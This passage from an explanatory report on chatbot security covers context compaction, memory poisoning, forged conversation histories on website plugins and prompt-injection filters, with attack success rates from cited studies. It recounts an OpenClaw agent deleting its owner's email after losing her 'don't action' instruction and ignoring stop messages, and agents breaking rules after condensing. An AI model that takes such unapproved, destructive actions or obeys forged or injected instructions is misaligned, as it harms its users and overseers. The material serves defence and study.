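With the shorter window, the whole chain averages no more than two affected replies, including the first, while with the longer one, contamination tends to spread until it affects most of the recent replies. In the reading group, each reply stays in the window for the next two replies, so contamination tends to die out if q is below a half.

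In the model, each affected reply has an independent chance of influencing a later one, whatever else is in the context. In real conversations, these chances aren't independent. Several replies that repeat a claim may reinforce each other, as examples do in many-shot jailbreaking, while a user who corrects the bot may make another repetition less likely. The values of q are also invented. An operator could estimate q for its own bot by placing a false claim in an old reply and counting how often the next reply repeats it.

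The operator can also leave the bot's old replies out of the context window. This keeps a claim in one reply from influencing later ones unless a user repeats it, but it also means the bot can't explain or correct what it said earlier.

### Keeping the operator's instructions in place

A badly implemented sliding window can also remove the system prompt. If the library's application stores the prompt as the first item in the same list as the messages and sends only the last ten items, the prompt drops out when message 10 arrives. The bot then answers without the prompt's opening hours, loan rules or limits on subjects. Its answers may still sound normal, so staff may not notice.

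The remedy is to pin the system prompt, which means storing it outside the history and adding it to every request. All the token counts for the reading group include the pinned prompt. It takes up 200 tokens, a sixth of what the model receives with the ten-message window.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested agents without such protection. Agents based on seven models received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and then did a long stretch of ordinary work. The application condensed the history before a user asked for the forbidden action. The agents never broke a rule when the full history was in the context, but they did in 30% of tests after it was condensed.

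In a smaller test with three models, condensing did not increase violations when the rule was in a system message that the application preserved. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule came from a user's message, and by 45 when it came from a memory entry. Chen also compared four ways of condensing and found that keeping only recent text was the worst, with violations in 38% of tests, while a method that also kept the oldest turn had none.

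Pinning the rules reduced violations to zero across all seven models and added only about 47 tokens after each condensing. The agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions in a separate test, so pinning did not make them too cautious. These results come from a single-author preprint with nine simulated tasks and deliberately short summaries. When Chen allowed summaries of 300 words instead of 15, violations fell from 28% to 7%, so operators who allow longer summaries should expect fewer violations. Pinning is still worthwhile for them because it adds so few tokens.

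A pinned rule is still text that the model may not follow. In a harder test, a recent message with a false claim of operator authority led agents to break pinned rules 17% of the time. Labelling the rules as the operator's own lowered this to 10%. Pinning therefore prevents accidental loss of rules much better than it prevents prompt injection.

### The OpenClaw agent that lost an instruction

A bot can also do damage when it loses a user's instruction. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that her OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her email. In posts reproduced by Willison, she said she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". Her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, or condensing of the context, and she said the agent lost her instruction in the process.

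Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that the same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue said that trusting it with her real inbox was a "rookie mistake". She could not stop the agent from her phone and had to end its processes on the computer where it ran.

Accounts differ on how many emails the agent deleted. Windows Central mentions hundreds. Kate Crawford, a researcher quoted in Ahmed's *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (2026), said it deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails, and attributes the explanation about compaction to Yue. All three accounts trace back to Yue's own reports.

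Yue was not certain of the cause. Before the incident, she had deleted the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, but she said she might have missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop. Her screenshot shows that she sent several stop messages within about three minutes, so they were probably too recent for a summary to have dropped them.

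An experiment by Wang and colleagues makes her explanation plausible. They gave an agent a similar task and the same instruction to wait, compacted its context at 100,000 tokens, and then told it to continue without approving any deletions. They ran 100 sessions. No agent deleted anything before compaction, but 30 did afterwards. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and 28 of those had deletions. Only two of the 25 sessions that kept the instruction did. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

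The agent apologised to Yue and said it had saved the rule to memory. That might not be enough, because the rules in Chen's memory entries were almost as vulnerable to condensing as those in users' messages. OpenClaw can reinsert sections of its owner's standing instructions after each compaction, but its documentation says this is off by default.

### What summaries drop and what they keep

Wang and colleagues tested several ways of condensing long transcripts and found that they preserved only 17% of users' standing instructions on average. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that 81% survived in 44 real coding sessions. The tests were very different. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller models and placed a single instruction at the start of about 100,000 tokens of unrelated text, while Salle and colleagues studied instructions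 that were part of users' actual work.

Both groups found that some instructions were more likely to be lost than others. In the coding sessions, summaries dropped 6.2% of users' descriptions of what to build, 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary includes what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without the restrictions. In the reading group, a summary might record that the members want a room for eight people on Thursday but omit that one of them can't climb stairs.

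The losses can build up when each summary replaces an earlier one. In another test, Salle and colleagues gave coding agents three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the request for a summary explicitly asked for constraints. The losses also varied widely by model, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73. Chen likewise found that the model writing the summary mattered more than the one acting on it. GLM-5.1 broke few rules when using its own summaries, but broke them in 53% of tests when using DeepSeek's.

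A small public chat should fare better than these long sessions. Wang and colleagues found that condensing 10,000 tokens preserved up to about 90% of instructions in one set of transcripts, and the reading group's whole history is well under half that length. Even so, if each of the three summaries independently had a 90% chance of keeping Ana's need, it would have only a 73% chance of surviving all three.

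Wang and colleagues reduced the losses by having a small model pick out users' standing instructions and add them to the summary as a separate list. More than 90% of the instructions then survived. This suits a private agent, whose user is entitled to give it instructions. On a public bot, the same list could preserve a stranger's prompt injection that the summary might otherwise drop. An operator could pin its own rules for everyone and keep each user's instructions only in that user's history.

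A summary can also make a false claim more convincing. Ben may have written that the upstairs room has a lift now, followed by a laughing face. A summary that reads "the upstairs room has a lift" leaves out Ben's name and the sign that he was joking, so the model that answers Ana has fewer clues that the claim is false. Recording who said what in the summary would help, but it would use more tokens.

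Operators can't always check for such errors. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a service for developers that condenses the context into an encrypted item not meant for people to interpret. Operators need a readable summary, such as the one OpenClaw saves in its transcript file, to see whether a false claim has survived.

### How saved notes survive a reset

Some bots also have long-term memory, notes that the application saves outside the conversation and can add to the context of later ones. A reset clears the conversation but leaves the notes. If the reading group's bot had saved a note that the upstairs room has a lift, the false claim could return the next day, even after Ben's joke and every reply based on it had been cleared. In the simple model of contamination, w has no fixed limit for such a note, because the note can enter the context of any later reply.

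Newer studies have found the same problem that Greshake and colleagues found in their test chatbot's notes. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that agents typically retrieve saved notes without checking where they came from. In its tests of two agents, attempts to contaminate their memory succeeded about half the time on average, and existing defences against prompt injection did not solve the problem.

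In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied false memories about a user that an assistant saved from outside material, such as a document or web page. These memories could go unused at first and then affect several later conversations. GPT-5.5 saved them in up to 99.8% of tests. When an assistant later retrieved one, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model. The researchers designed the material to have this effect, so a casual joke like Ben's would probably succeed less often.

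A memory system's design changes the risk but doesn't remove it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) tested five memory systems on 155 series of tasks that ran over several sessions. All five were susceptible, although the effects on later behaviour varied substantially. Inspecting the saved notes may not be enough. *MemForm* (2026) found that the order in which an agent combines its experiences into memory can change its behaviour, even when it keeps exactly the same experiences.

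A feature meant to protect useful information can make this worse. Before compaction, OpenClaw can have the model write important information to a file so that the summary can't erase it. If the model mistakes a false claim for important information, it saves that too. However, OpenClaw's *Memory* (2026) says that the main long-term memory file should load only in the owner's private session, never in a group chat.

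A public bot often doesn't need long-term memory. The library's bot can look up rooms and opening hours in records that only the staff can edit. If the operator wants the bot to remember people, the bot can keep separate notes for each user, record who supplied each note and delete the notes after a set time. A user could still contaminate their own notes, but not anyone else's.

### Why shorter contexts also save money and time

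Operators often shorten contexts for reasons unrelated to security, such as cost. OpenAI charges for the history resent with every request. Sending the whole history for each of the reading group's eight replies, including the answer to Ana, would take 19,600 tokens in total. The reset reduces this to 11,200, and the ten-message window reduces it to 9,100.

A summary saves less than its short context suggests, because a model has to read the old messages to write it. In the reading group, the replies take 11,600 tokens and the three summaries take 3,400, for a total of 15,000. Writing the summaries adds another 600. The saving would be larger in a longer chat, because the full history would keep growing.

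Another reason to shorten a bot's memory is speed. TrueFoundry, a company whose software connects applications to AI models, recommends compaction to balance quality, cost and delay as conversations grow. Compaction gives the model less text to process for each reply, but a reply takes longer if the application writes a summary while the user is waiting. Extra checks need not add much delay. The small model that Wang and colleagues used to list instructions took at most 12.93 seconds for transcripts that averaged 257 user messages, or about a twentieth of a second per message.

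A limit that suits these purposes may do nothing for security. An example in OpenAI's guide starts compaction at 200,000 tokens. At 100 tokens a message, the reading group would reach that after nearly 2,000 messages, and Ben's joke would stay in the context until then. Many agent programs compact even later, when the context window is 90 to 95% full, according to Salle and colleagues. Operators who want to limit contamination have to choose a much lower threshold, based on how many replies they are willing to let a hostile message influence.

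## Website chatbots that accept a forged conversation history

Shortening a bot's memory as a defence relies on the history being genuine. On many websites, the visitor's browser stores the conversation and sends it back with every new message, so a visitor with some technical knowledge can change it before it is sent. If the server doesn't check the history, the model receives the altered version. Preventing this requires history integrity, the assurance that the earlier messages the model receives are the ones the visitor and the bot actually exchanged.

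### Seventeen plugins on 10,000 websites

Small organisations often add a chatbot to their website with a plugin, ready-made software that connects the site to a commercial language model. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 of these plugins. Seven worked only with WordPress, the most widely used system for managing websites, and ten worked with any site. The 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the study after peer review.

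The researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for traces of the plugins. They found 10,417 sites in the August 2024 archive, including those of local governments, universities and airports, and 17,474 in the April 2025 archive. A trace in a page's code doesn't guarantee a working bot, and when the researchers visited 200 of the sites, bots answered on 125.

The researchers then installed each plugin on a test website, talked to the bot and read the traffic between browser and server. Three plugins kept one connection open for the whole conversation and tied the history to it. The other 14 sent each message as a separate request, so the history had to be stored between requests. Six of these stored it on a server, while the other eight relied on the visitor's browser and didn't check that the history it sent back was genuine.

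These eight plugins were on about 8,000 of the sites, and two of them accounted for more than 80% of those. Seven accepted forged messages under both the system and assistant labels, and the eighth only under the assistant label. Operators were unlikely to notice, because the plugins' dashboards showed no sign of the forgery.

### How much forging helped an attacker

To measure the effect, Kaya's team simulated a sales bot for a water bottle brand and tried to make it write program code, reveal its system prompt, or use a notification tool to send the company's staff a link the team had chosen. They tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

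The researchers gave the bot one of three system prompts: a basic instruction to act as a sales agent, a stricter version that also prohibited unrelated tasks, and a third that added an explicit ban on coding. They based the first two on prompts common on real sites. They made ten attempts with each combination of model, prompt and task.

The baseline put the hostile instruction in an ordinary visitor's message, and the forged version presented it as an earlier reply from the bot. Each table cell gives the average success rate across all 11 models, first for the visitor's message and then for the forged reply.

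| Attacker's aim | Basic prompt | Stricter prompt | Stricter prompt with coding ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write program code | 10% → 59% | 0% → 38% | 0% → 15% |
| Reveal the system prompt | 28% → 41% | 0% → 38% | 1% → 42% |
| Misuse the notification tool | 37% → 48% | 38% → 67% | 37% → 71% |

Kaya and colleagues summarise the advantage of forging as three- to eightfold, but it varies more than that between tasks. Averaged over the whole table, success rose from 17% to 47%, a little under threefold. Forging made less difference to the notification tool because many models misused it even without a forged history. Three cells had a baseline of zero, so no ratio can be calculated for them.

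Forging a system message, which normally comes from the operator, could be even more effective. Only the five OpenAI models allowed this, because Anthropic's and Google's services accepted a single system message and returned an error if a request contained another. With the basic prompt, the OpenAI models wrote code in 98% of attempts when the instruction came in a forged system message, and never when it came from the visitor. The explicit ban on coding reduced the rate for forged system messages to 24%.

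Newer models have replaced all 11, so the exact rates are weak evidence about a bot built today. The comparison between the two positions is more useful because the instruction was the same in both.

The researchers also tested forged messages on 300 live websites that used the most common plugin. A plain request for the system prompt worked on 1% of the sites, while a forged message worked on 56% when labelled as a system message and 55% when labelled as an assistant message. This gap overstates the effect of forging, because the plain request lacked the forged message's persuasive wording. The researchers couldn't see the real prompts, so they counted an attempt as successful if the answer read like a set of instructions. Nearly all the prompts they obtained included an instruction to turn away unrelated questions, which suggests that operators had tried to set limits and that forging could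 get around them.

### Why a model continues from words it never wrote

A model keeps no record of what it wrote earlier, so it has nothing to check a forged reply against. If the forged reply shows the bot agreeing to help with programming, the model is likely to go on and write the program.

Users normally benefit from this consistency. Suppose a visitor asks the library's bot to describe the three meeting rooms one at a time. After the first description, the visitor says "next", and the bot should describe the second room. It can only do so by treating the earlier reply as its own.

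Forging the history also bypasses instruction hierarchy training. Kaya's team points out that changing one token, the role label, takes a hostile message outside the situations covered in that training. Their baseline supports this explanation, because attempts to get the chatbot to write code by asking in a visitor's message nearly always failed.

However, models don't always accept a false statement that appears under their own name. Giovanny and colleagues compared five ways of introducing a falsehood into 15-turn conversations, with 100 conversations per model for each. Only one of the five involved forging the history. The researchers replaced the model's fourth reply with a false statement, then asked a question that built on it. Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite accepted the statement in 0.1% of the later turns and GLM-4.5-Air in 2.5%.

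Other ways of presenting the same falsehoods worked much better. When the new message contained what looked like a verified search result, Gemini accepted the claim in 68.2% of turns and GLM in 15.8%. With a faulty argument, the rates were only 3.6% and 5.6%. In more than 80% of the conversations in which Gemini or GLM accepted a falsehood and then returned to the truth, the model later accepted the falsehood again, perhaps because the false text was still in the context.

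The forgeries in these tests had different aims from those that succeeded on the plugins, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Giovanny's team contradicted facts, such as who was the first US president, that the models had learned in training and had already stated correctly earlier in the conversation. The follow-up question also gave the wrong position for the forged reply, an error the models might have detected. In the plugin tests, the forged text concerned what the bot was supposed to be doing, and a model has no outside knowledge of that.

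A forged claim about an organisation's own rules probably falls somewhere in between. No model learns from its training that a particular library shuts at six on Fridays, so a forged reply giving an earlier closing time might be hard to reject unless the system prompt or a retrieved page contained the correct time.

### Customer reviews in the bot's context

An attacker can sometimes plant text on the website instead of forging the history. Fifteen of the 17 plugins could collect text from the operator's website to help the bot answer questions about the site. In tests, their collection tools also took in text written by other people, such as customer reviews.

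To find out how often this happened in practice, Kaya's team randomly chose 100 online shops with working bots from the most common plugin. Of these, 36 showed customer reviews on their product pages. The researchers asked each of those 36 bots about customers' complaints, and 13 gave specific details from the reviews. These 13 were 13% of the sample and more than a third of the shops with visible reviews. Given the sample size, the true share among shops using this plugin could be from about 8% to 21%. The method may also have missed some cases, because the researchers asked each bot at most five questions and some bots refused to discuss customers.

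The researchers planted nothing on these sites, so the 13 cases show exposure rather than successful attacks. They tested an attack on their simulated shop, using a review written to make the bot search for a rival brand and show the results. With the basic prompt and no markers around the collected text, the attack worked in 41% of attempts when the application added the text to the system prompt, and in 13% when it labelled the text as tool output. Seven of the real plugins put collected text under the system label, which gave a stranger's review the same authority as the operator's instructions.

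Kaya and colleagues recommend that plugins use the tool label for collected text. They also built a program that finds the parts of a web page where customers write, so that the operator can leave them out. In a test on three pages from each of ten shops, the program made one false detection and cost about five US cents per page. Stricter prompts did little to protect the notification tool, but adding explicit rules to the tool's own instructions cut successful attacks by 40 to 75%. The conference's reviewers noted that it is unclear how well these defences would work against attackers who adapt to them.

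### Keeping the history on the server, or signing it

The most direct repair for forged histories is for the server to keep the conversation itself. At the library, this would work as follows:

1. When a visitor opens the chat, the server creates an empty history and gives the browser a long random number that identifies it.
2. The browser sends back only this number and the visitor's new message.
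3. The server looks up the history, adds the new message under the user label and sends everything to the model.
4. The server stores the model's reply and sends the browser a copy to display.

The visitor can still change the browser's copy of the conversation, but the server never reads it. The number that identifies each conversation must be hard to guess, or strangers could continue each other's conversations. An operator can also store conversations with a model provider's service, as long as the browser can't write to it directly.

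Some operators may not want to store what visitors write. They can leave the history in the browser and sign it, using a secret key that never leaves the server:

1. After each reply, the server uses the key to compute a short code from the whole history, including the role labels and the order of the messages.
2. The browser keeps the history and the code.
3. When the visitor writes again, the browser returns both with the new message.
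4. The server computes the code again from the history it has received.
5. If the codes match, the server adds the new message under the user label and calls the model. If they differ, it rejects the request.

Changing a single word of the history changes the code, and a visitor without the key can't compute the new one. An ordinary hash, which anyone can compute from a text, would not be enough if the browser stored it, because the visitor could alter the history and replace the old hash with a matching one.

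The code also has to cover the whole history. If the server signed each message separately, a visitor could rearrange genuine messages and every signature would still be valid. For example, a visitor could take the bot's reply "Yes, that's fine" to a question about bringing a pram and move it after a question about keeping a book until Christmas.

Signing also doesn't stop a visitor from reusing an old history, because its code stays valid. A visitor who dislikes the bot's fourth reply can resend the history as it stood after the third and ask a different question, as often as they like. To prevent this, the server has to store how far each conversation has got.

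Kaya's team told the makers of the eight plugins about the flaw in October 2024. By December, the maker of the most common plugin had moved the history to its server. The maker of the second most common said that some of its features relied on changing messages, and made the plugin log a warning when it detected a forgery. The other six had not fixed the flaw by the time of the study. In the April 2025 count, the seven plugins that still accepted forged histories were on about 5,700 sites.

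### What integrity checks caught and what they let through

Giovanny and colleagues tested a hash check on Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite, using two of their ten facts. The check caught all 20 altered histories. It let through all 40 conversations in which the falsehood came in the new message, and Gemini accepted the falsehood every time. The check prevented very little in this test, because Gemini had accepted the altered replies in under 1% of turns without it.

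Three of the four researchers then compared several kinds of defence over 3,249 simulated conversations in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026). They report that a hash check caught all 126 altered histories with each of two models. It raised no false alarms in 600 conversations with genuine histories. Both results are expected, because a text's hash stays the same unless the text is changed.

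The hash check caught none of 20 alterations when the attacker could also replace the stored hash, so the key has to be secret or the hash out of the attacker's reach. It also caught none of 20 false claims that arrived in the new message.

Like the hash check, signed histories and a tamper-evident log detected every altered history but none of the commands in new messages. Four older defences against prompt injection flagged all the commands but only 10% of the altered histories, and they also flagged 35 to 50% of harmless conversations. The figures for harmless conversations are rough because they come from only 20 conversations for each defence.

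Detecting a forgery didn't always change the outcome. When the researchers altered one of GLM-4.5-Air's earlier replies, the model accepted false claims in 2.7% of turns with the check and 2.5% without it. A hash check had a clearer benefit in 35 cases from an outside test of attacks on agents' memories, where it reduced the attacks' success rate from 77.1% to 37.1%. The plugin experiments give public websites a stronger reason to protect the history, because forged instructions worked far more often there than forged facts did here.

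The check slowed replies by a median of 11.6% (about half a second) on Gemini and 13.8% (about three seconds) on GLM, exceeding the 5% limit the researchers had set. Computing a hash takes microseconds, so most of the delay probably had another cause, such as varying response times from the model providers.

An integrity check cannot detect false or hostile text that somebody really sent, because a valid code shows only that nobody has changed the history since the server signed it. If a visitor tells the library's bot to answer in rhyme, the server stores or signs that message like any other. Ben's joke about the lift would also pass, as would the bot's later replies repeating it, because the reading group and the bot did write them. The posts that Grok read in public threads were genuine too.

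An attacker can also spread a false claim over several messages that each look harmless. The checks flagged none of the 120 conversations that used either this method or fabricated chains of reasoning. The fabricated reasoning never worked, but splitting the claim into six parts led Gemini to accept it in 30.0% of turns and GLM in 17.7%.

Both studies are preprints and name no journal or conference, so they have apparently not been peer reviewed. The same small group designed the attacks and built the defences, and language models scored the answers. In the later study, two people reviewed 440 of these scores and agreed with 95.0% and 97.3% of them. The results on what each check can detect depend less on this scoring, because the researchers could count the alarms.

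### Why a turn cap fails without a genuine history

Suppose the library allows five turns per conversation and counts the requests from each browser. A visitor sends one request that contains an invented history of 40 turns. The library counts one request, but at 80 tokens a turn the model receives 3,200 tokens of forged conversation. Clearing the chat after the fifth request wouldn't help, because the visitor could send the same history again. A daily limit on messages has the same weakness, since the whole forged conversation counts as only one message.

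The server therefore has to apply the cap to the text it is about to send to the model. It can count the turns and tokens and reject any request that exceeds the limit. This would restore some protection against attacks that need a lot of text, such as many-shot jailbreaking.

Even when a chatbot counts turns correctly, an attacker can forge a short history. A five-turn cap allows four earlier turns, and the attacks on the simulated sales bot needed only one forged message. A sliding window of the latest ten messages has the same problem, because an attacker could forge all ten.

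The cap works again when the history is genuine, because the visitor has to send four real messages to fill four turns, and the model can refuse each one. If the operator signs histories but doesn't record how far each conversation has got, the visitor can return to the third turn repeatedly and try a new fourth message each time without reaching the cap. The server then needs a separate limit on total requests.

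## Filters that reject suspicious messages

Keeping or signing the history ensures that the visitor sent each message, but a genuine message can still be hostile. An operator can use an input filter to reject hostile messages before the bot answers them. If the application also leaves rejected messages out of the history, they can't contaminate later replies. But when attacks are rare, a filter can reject far more harmless messages than hostile ones.

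### Word lists, trained classifiers and judges

The simplest filter is a list of words and patterns. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) includes one as a baseline for comparing filters. It covered phrases that tell a model to disregard its instructions, attempts to obtain the system prompt, requests to play a role, and signs of encoded text, and it rejected a message after a single match. Such a list is fast, and the operator can see why it rejected a message. But it checks only the wording, so it misses attacks whose wording isn't on the list, and it may reject a library visitor's question about whether to ignore the previous reminder about a book.

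A trained classifier is a model, usually much smaller than the bot's, that learns from labelled examples to score each message between 0 and 1. The application rejects messages that score above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold blocks fewer harmless messages but lets more attacks through. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, trained their classifier on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 attacks. A classifier can recognise an attack that shares no exact phrase with its examples, but it usually receives only the message, with no information about the bot's purpose.

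The third kind of filter is a second language model that acts as a judge, following written instructions from the operator that can describe the bot's task. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) gave two such judges a user's request and a text returned by a tool, and asked whether the text was an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. A classifier that receives only the text can't compare it with the request.

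Attackers can also try to manipulate the judge. Willison warned of this in 2022 with an example by Marco Buono, in which the inspected text included a sentence addressed to the judge, and the judge reported that no injection had taken place. Judges can also be slow. In Li and Liu's tests, GPT-4o took 7.9 seconds per message, while their own classifier took 15 milliseconds. Newer judges may be faster, but a visitor would notice a delay of several seconds before every reply.

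### Why most rejections can be wrong

Suppose a public bot receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 1,000 are hostile. Its filter catches 95% of the hostile messages and wrongly rejects 1% of the rest. It blocks 950 hostile messages and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the messages it blocks are hostile. Harmless messages are 999 times as common as hostile ones, so even a small error rate on them can produce more rejections than the hostile messages do.

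The table shows how this changes with the filter's false positive rate and the share of hostile messages. The filter catches 95% of attacks in every row.

| Hostile messages per million | Harmless messages wrongly rejected | Hostile messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 950 | 500 | 66% |
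| 100,000 | 1% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

In the last row, one message in ten is hostile, as might happen when a bot becomes a target on social media, as Remoteli.io's did. A filter that mostly annoys honest users in an ordinary week can be well worth having during such an attack.

The filter in the first row also affects many individual users. Someone who sends 20 harmless messages has a 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup> = 18% chance of at least one rejection, if the errors are independent. In practice, the same subjects and words tend to cause errors, so the errors are often not independent, and some users will have messages rejected repeatedly while others never will.

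Published test scores can hide this problem. Many tests report F1, which combines the share of attacks that a filter catches with the share of its rejections that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of attacks caught, and precision is the share of rejected messages that are attacks. On a test set in which half the messages are attacks, the filter in the first row would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 0.97. On the million messages, the same filter has a precision of 9% and an F1 of 0.16, because attacks are 500 times rarer there.

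### Harmless messages with suspicious words

Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject to measure how often filters reject harmless messages because they contain words common in attacks. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in another of ordinary messages, then kept the words that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed irrelevant words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, a third with one of the remaining words, a third with two and a third with three.

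The researchers compared several filters on these sentences, other harmless messages, and attacks from existing collections. A good filter has a high figure in the first column of the table and low figures in the other two.

| Filter | Attacks caught | Other harmless messages rejected | NotInject sentences rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 97.1% | 73.2% | 99.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 48.6% | 13.8% | 43.4% |
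| LakeraGuard | 53.2% | 9.1% | 12.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 28.3% | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 79.1% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| InjecGuard | 77.4% | 14.3% | 12.7% |

Meta's PromptGuard caught nearly every attack, largely because it rejected most messages. Llama Guard 3, a general safety filter also from Meta, rejected only one of 339 harmless sentences but missed most attacks.

InjecGuard, Li and Liu's own classifier, did better because of how they trained it. They fed a first version every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which it classed as attacks. A single token can't be an attack, so these results revealed its biases. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing such tokens, added the sentences to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. Wrongful rejections on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while the share of attacks caught rose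 from 76.0% to 77.4%. An existing method of correcting such biases reduced wrongful rejections almost as much but lowered the share of attacks caught to 65.5%.

These results probably overstate how well InjecGuard performs, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both the extra training sentences and the test sentences. The classifier still rejected 14.3% of the other harmless messages, far too many for most public bots. The researchers later renamed it PIGuard, and the peer-reviewed version of the paper is *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

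Shire and Kim found that training filters on harmless examples that resemble attacks helps mainly with sentences like those in the training data. It almost eliminated wrongful rejections of similar test sentences written for the study, but the filters still rejected many harmless prompts about security from public collections. One classifier with an F1 above 0.98 on the ordinary test rejected about a third of the public prompts. They tried every threshold for three types of classifier, each trained five times, but none kept F1 at 0.95 or above while rejecting at most 10% of those prompts.

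The prompts were chosen to be difficult, so a library should not expect the same rates. A software company's help bot might have rates closer to these, because its users ask about passwords, permissions and overriding settings.

Individual words seem to cause many of the errors. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that removing only the suspicious words from harmless prompts led filters to reject far fewer of them.

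Some newer filters do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that two rejected none of the sentences, while another, Granite, rejected 1.8% of those with one suspicious word and 10.6% of those with three. However, these are general safety filters for many kinds of harmful content. Llama Guard 3's results show that such a filter can avoid wrongful rejections and still miss most injections.

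Liu tested fifteen filters on the output of tools used by AI agents, such as booking records and bank confirmations. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of the harmless outputs and PIGuard flagged 29.5%. PIGuard rated a message confirming a password update as certain to be an attack. Agents read an average of 3.5 outputs per task, so these errors would have stopped 69.1% of tasks with ProtectAI v2 and 59.8% with PIGuard. If errors were independent, a 30% error rate would stop about 71% of tasks, which is close to the result for ProtectAI v2 but too high for PIGuard.

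The same filter could also do well on one collection of attacks and badly on another. With its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless texts, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in one collection and 2.1% in another. Horizon-Labs' filter, the best on agents' tool output, caught 82.2% and 100% of the attacks in two collections of such output, but only 37.7% in the collection where PIGuard caught 95.1%. The two judges had access to the user's request but caught 54 to 78% of the attacks in tool output, no better than the best classifiers. Liu attributes the differences largely to whether the text resembled the filter's training data. A published ranking is therefore a poor basis for choosing a filter, and an operator should test candidates on messages its own bot has received.

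### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system that blocks jailbreaks seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and gives unusually detailed figures on the filter's drawbacks. The system was not designed to stop prompt injection in general. It is based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, the list permits explaining school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model used the list to write training examples for two classifiers. One reads the input, and the other reads the reply as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway.

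In testing, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break the first prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype was impractical because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

The researchers then built an improved version that covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Computing costs rose by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. However, when the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider list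 of weapons, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

In January 2026, a successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the input and the reply together, which makes disguised answers easier to recognise. It then reduced the computation needed in two steps. First, a lighter classifier screened every exchange and passed only suspicious ones to the main classifier. Later, a linear probe replaced the lighter classifier. The probe reuses the activations that the model already computes while it writes, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score.

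If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier scores the exchange too, and the system combines them:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The table compares the four systems. An attack counts as a serious success if it got detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost (first = 100) | Serious successes per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
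|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Two stages work well because a mistake in the first stage uses some extra computing but doesn't affect the user. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the final system refused 0.05% of all traffic, or fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges passed on. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system requires roughly 1% more computing when it protects Claude Opus 4.

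The researchers' own comparison puts the older design's refusal rate at 0.073% of real traffic, so the new system's 0.05% is about a third lower. Anthropic also describes the rate as 87% lower than the original system's 0.38%, but this overstates the improvement because the 0.38% came from a small sample with a wide margin of error. The evidence on protection is also limited. The success rates are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 serious successes, so the differences between the last three systems could easily be chance.

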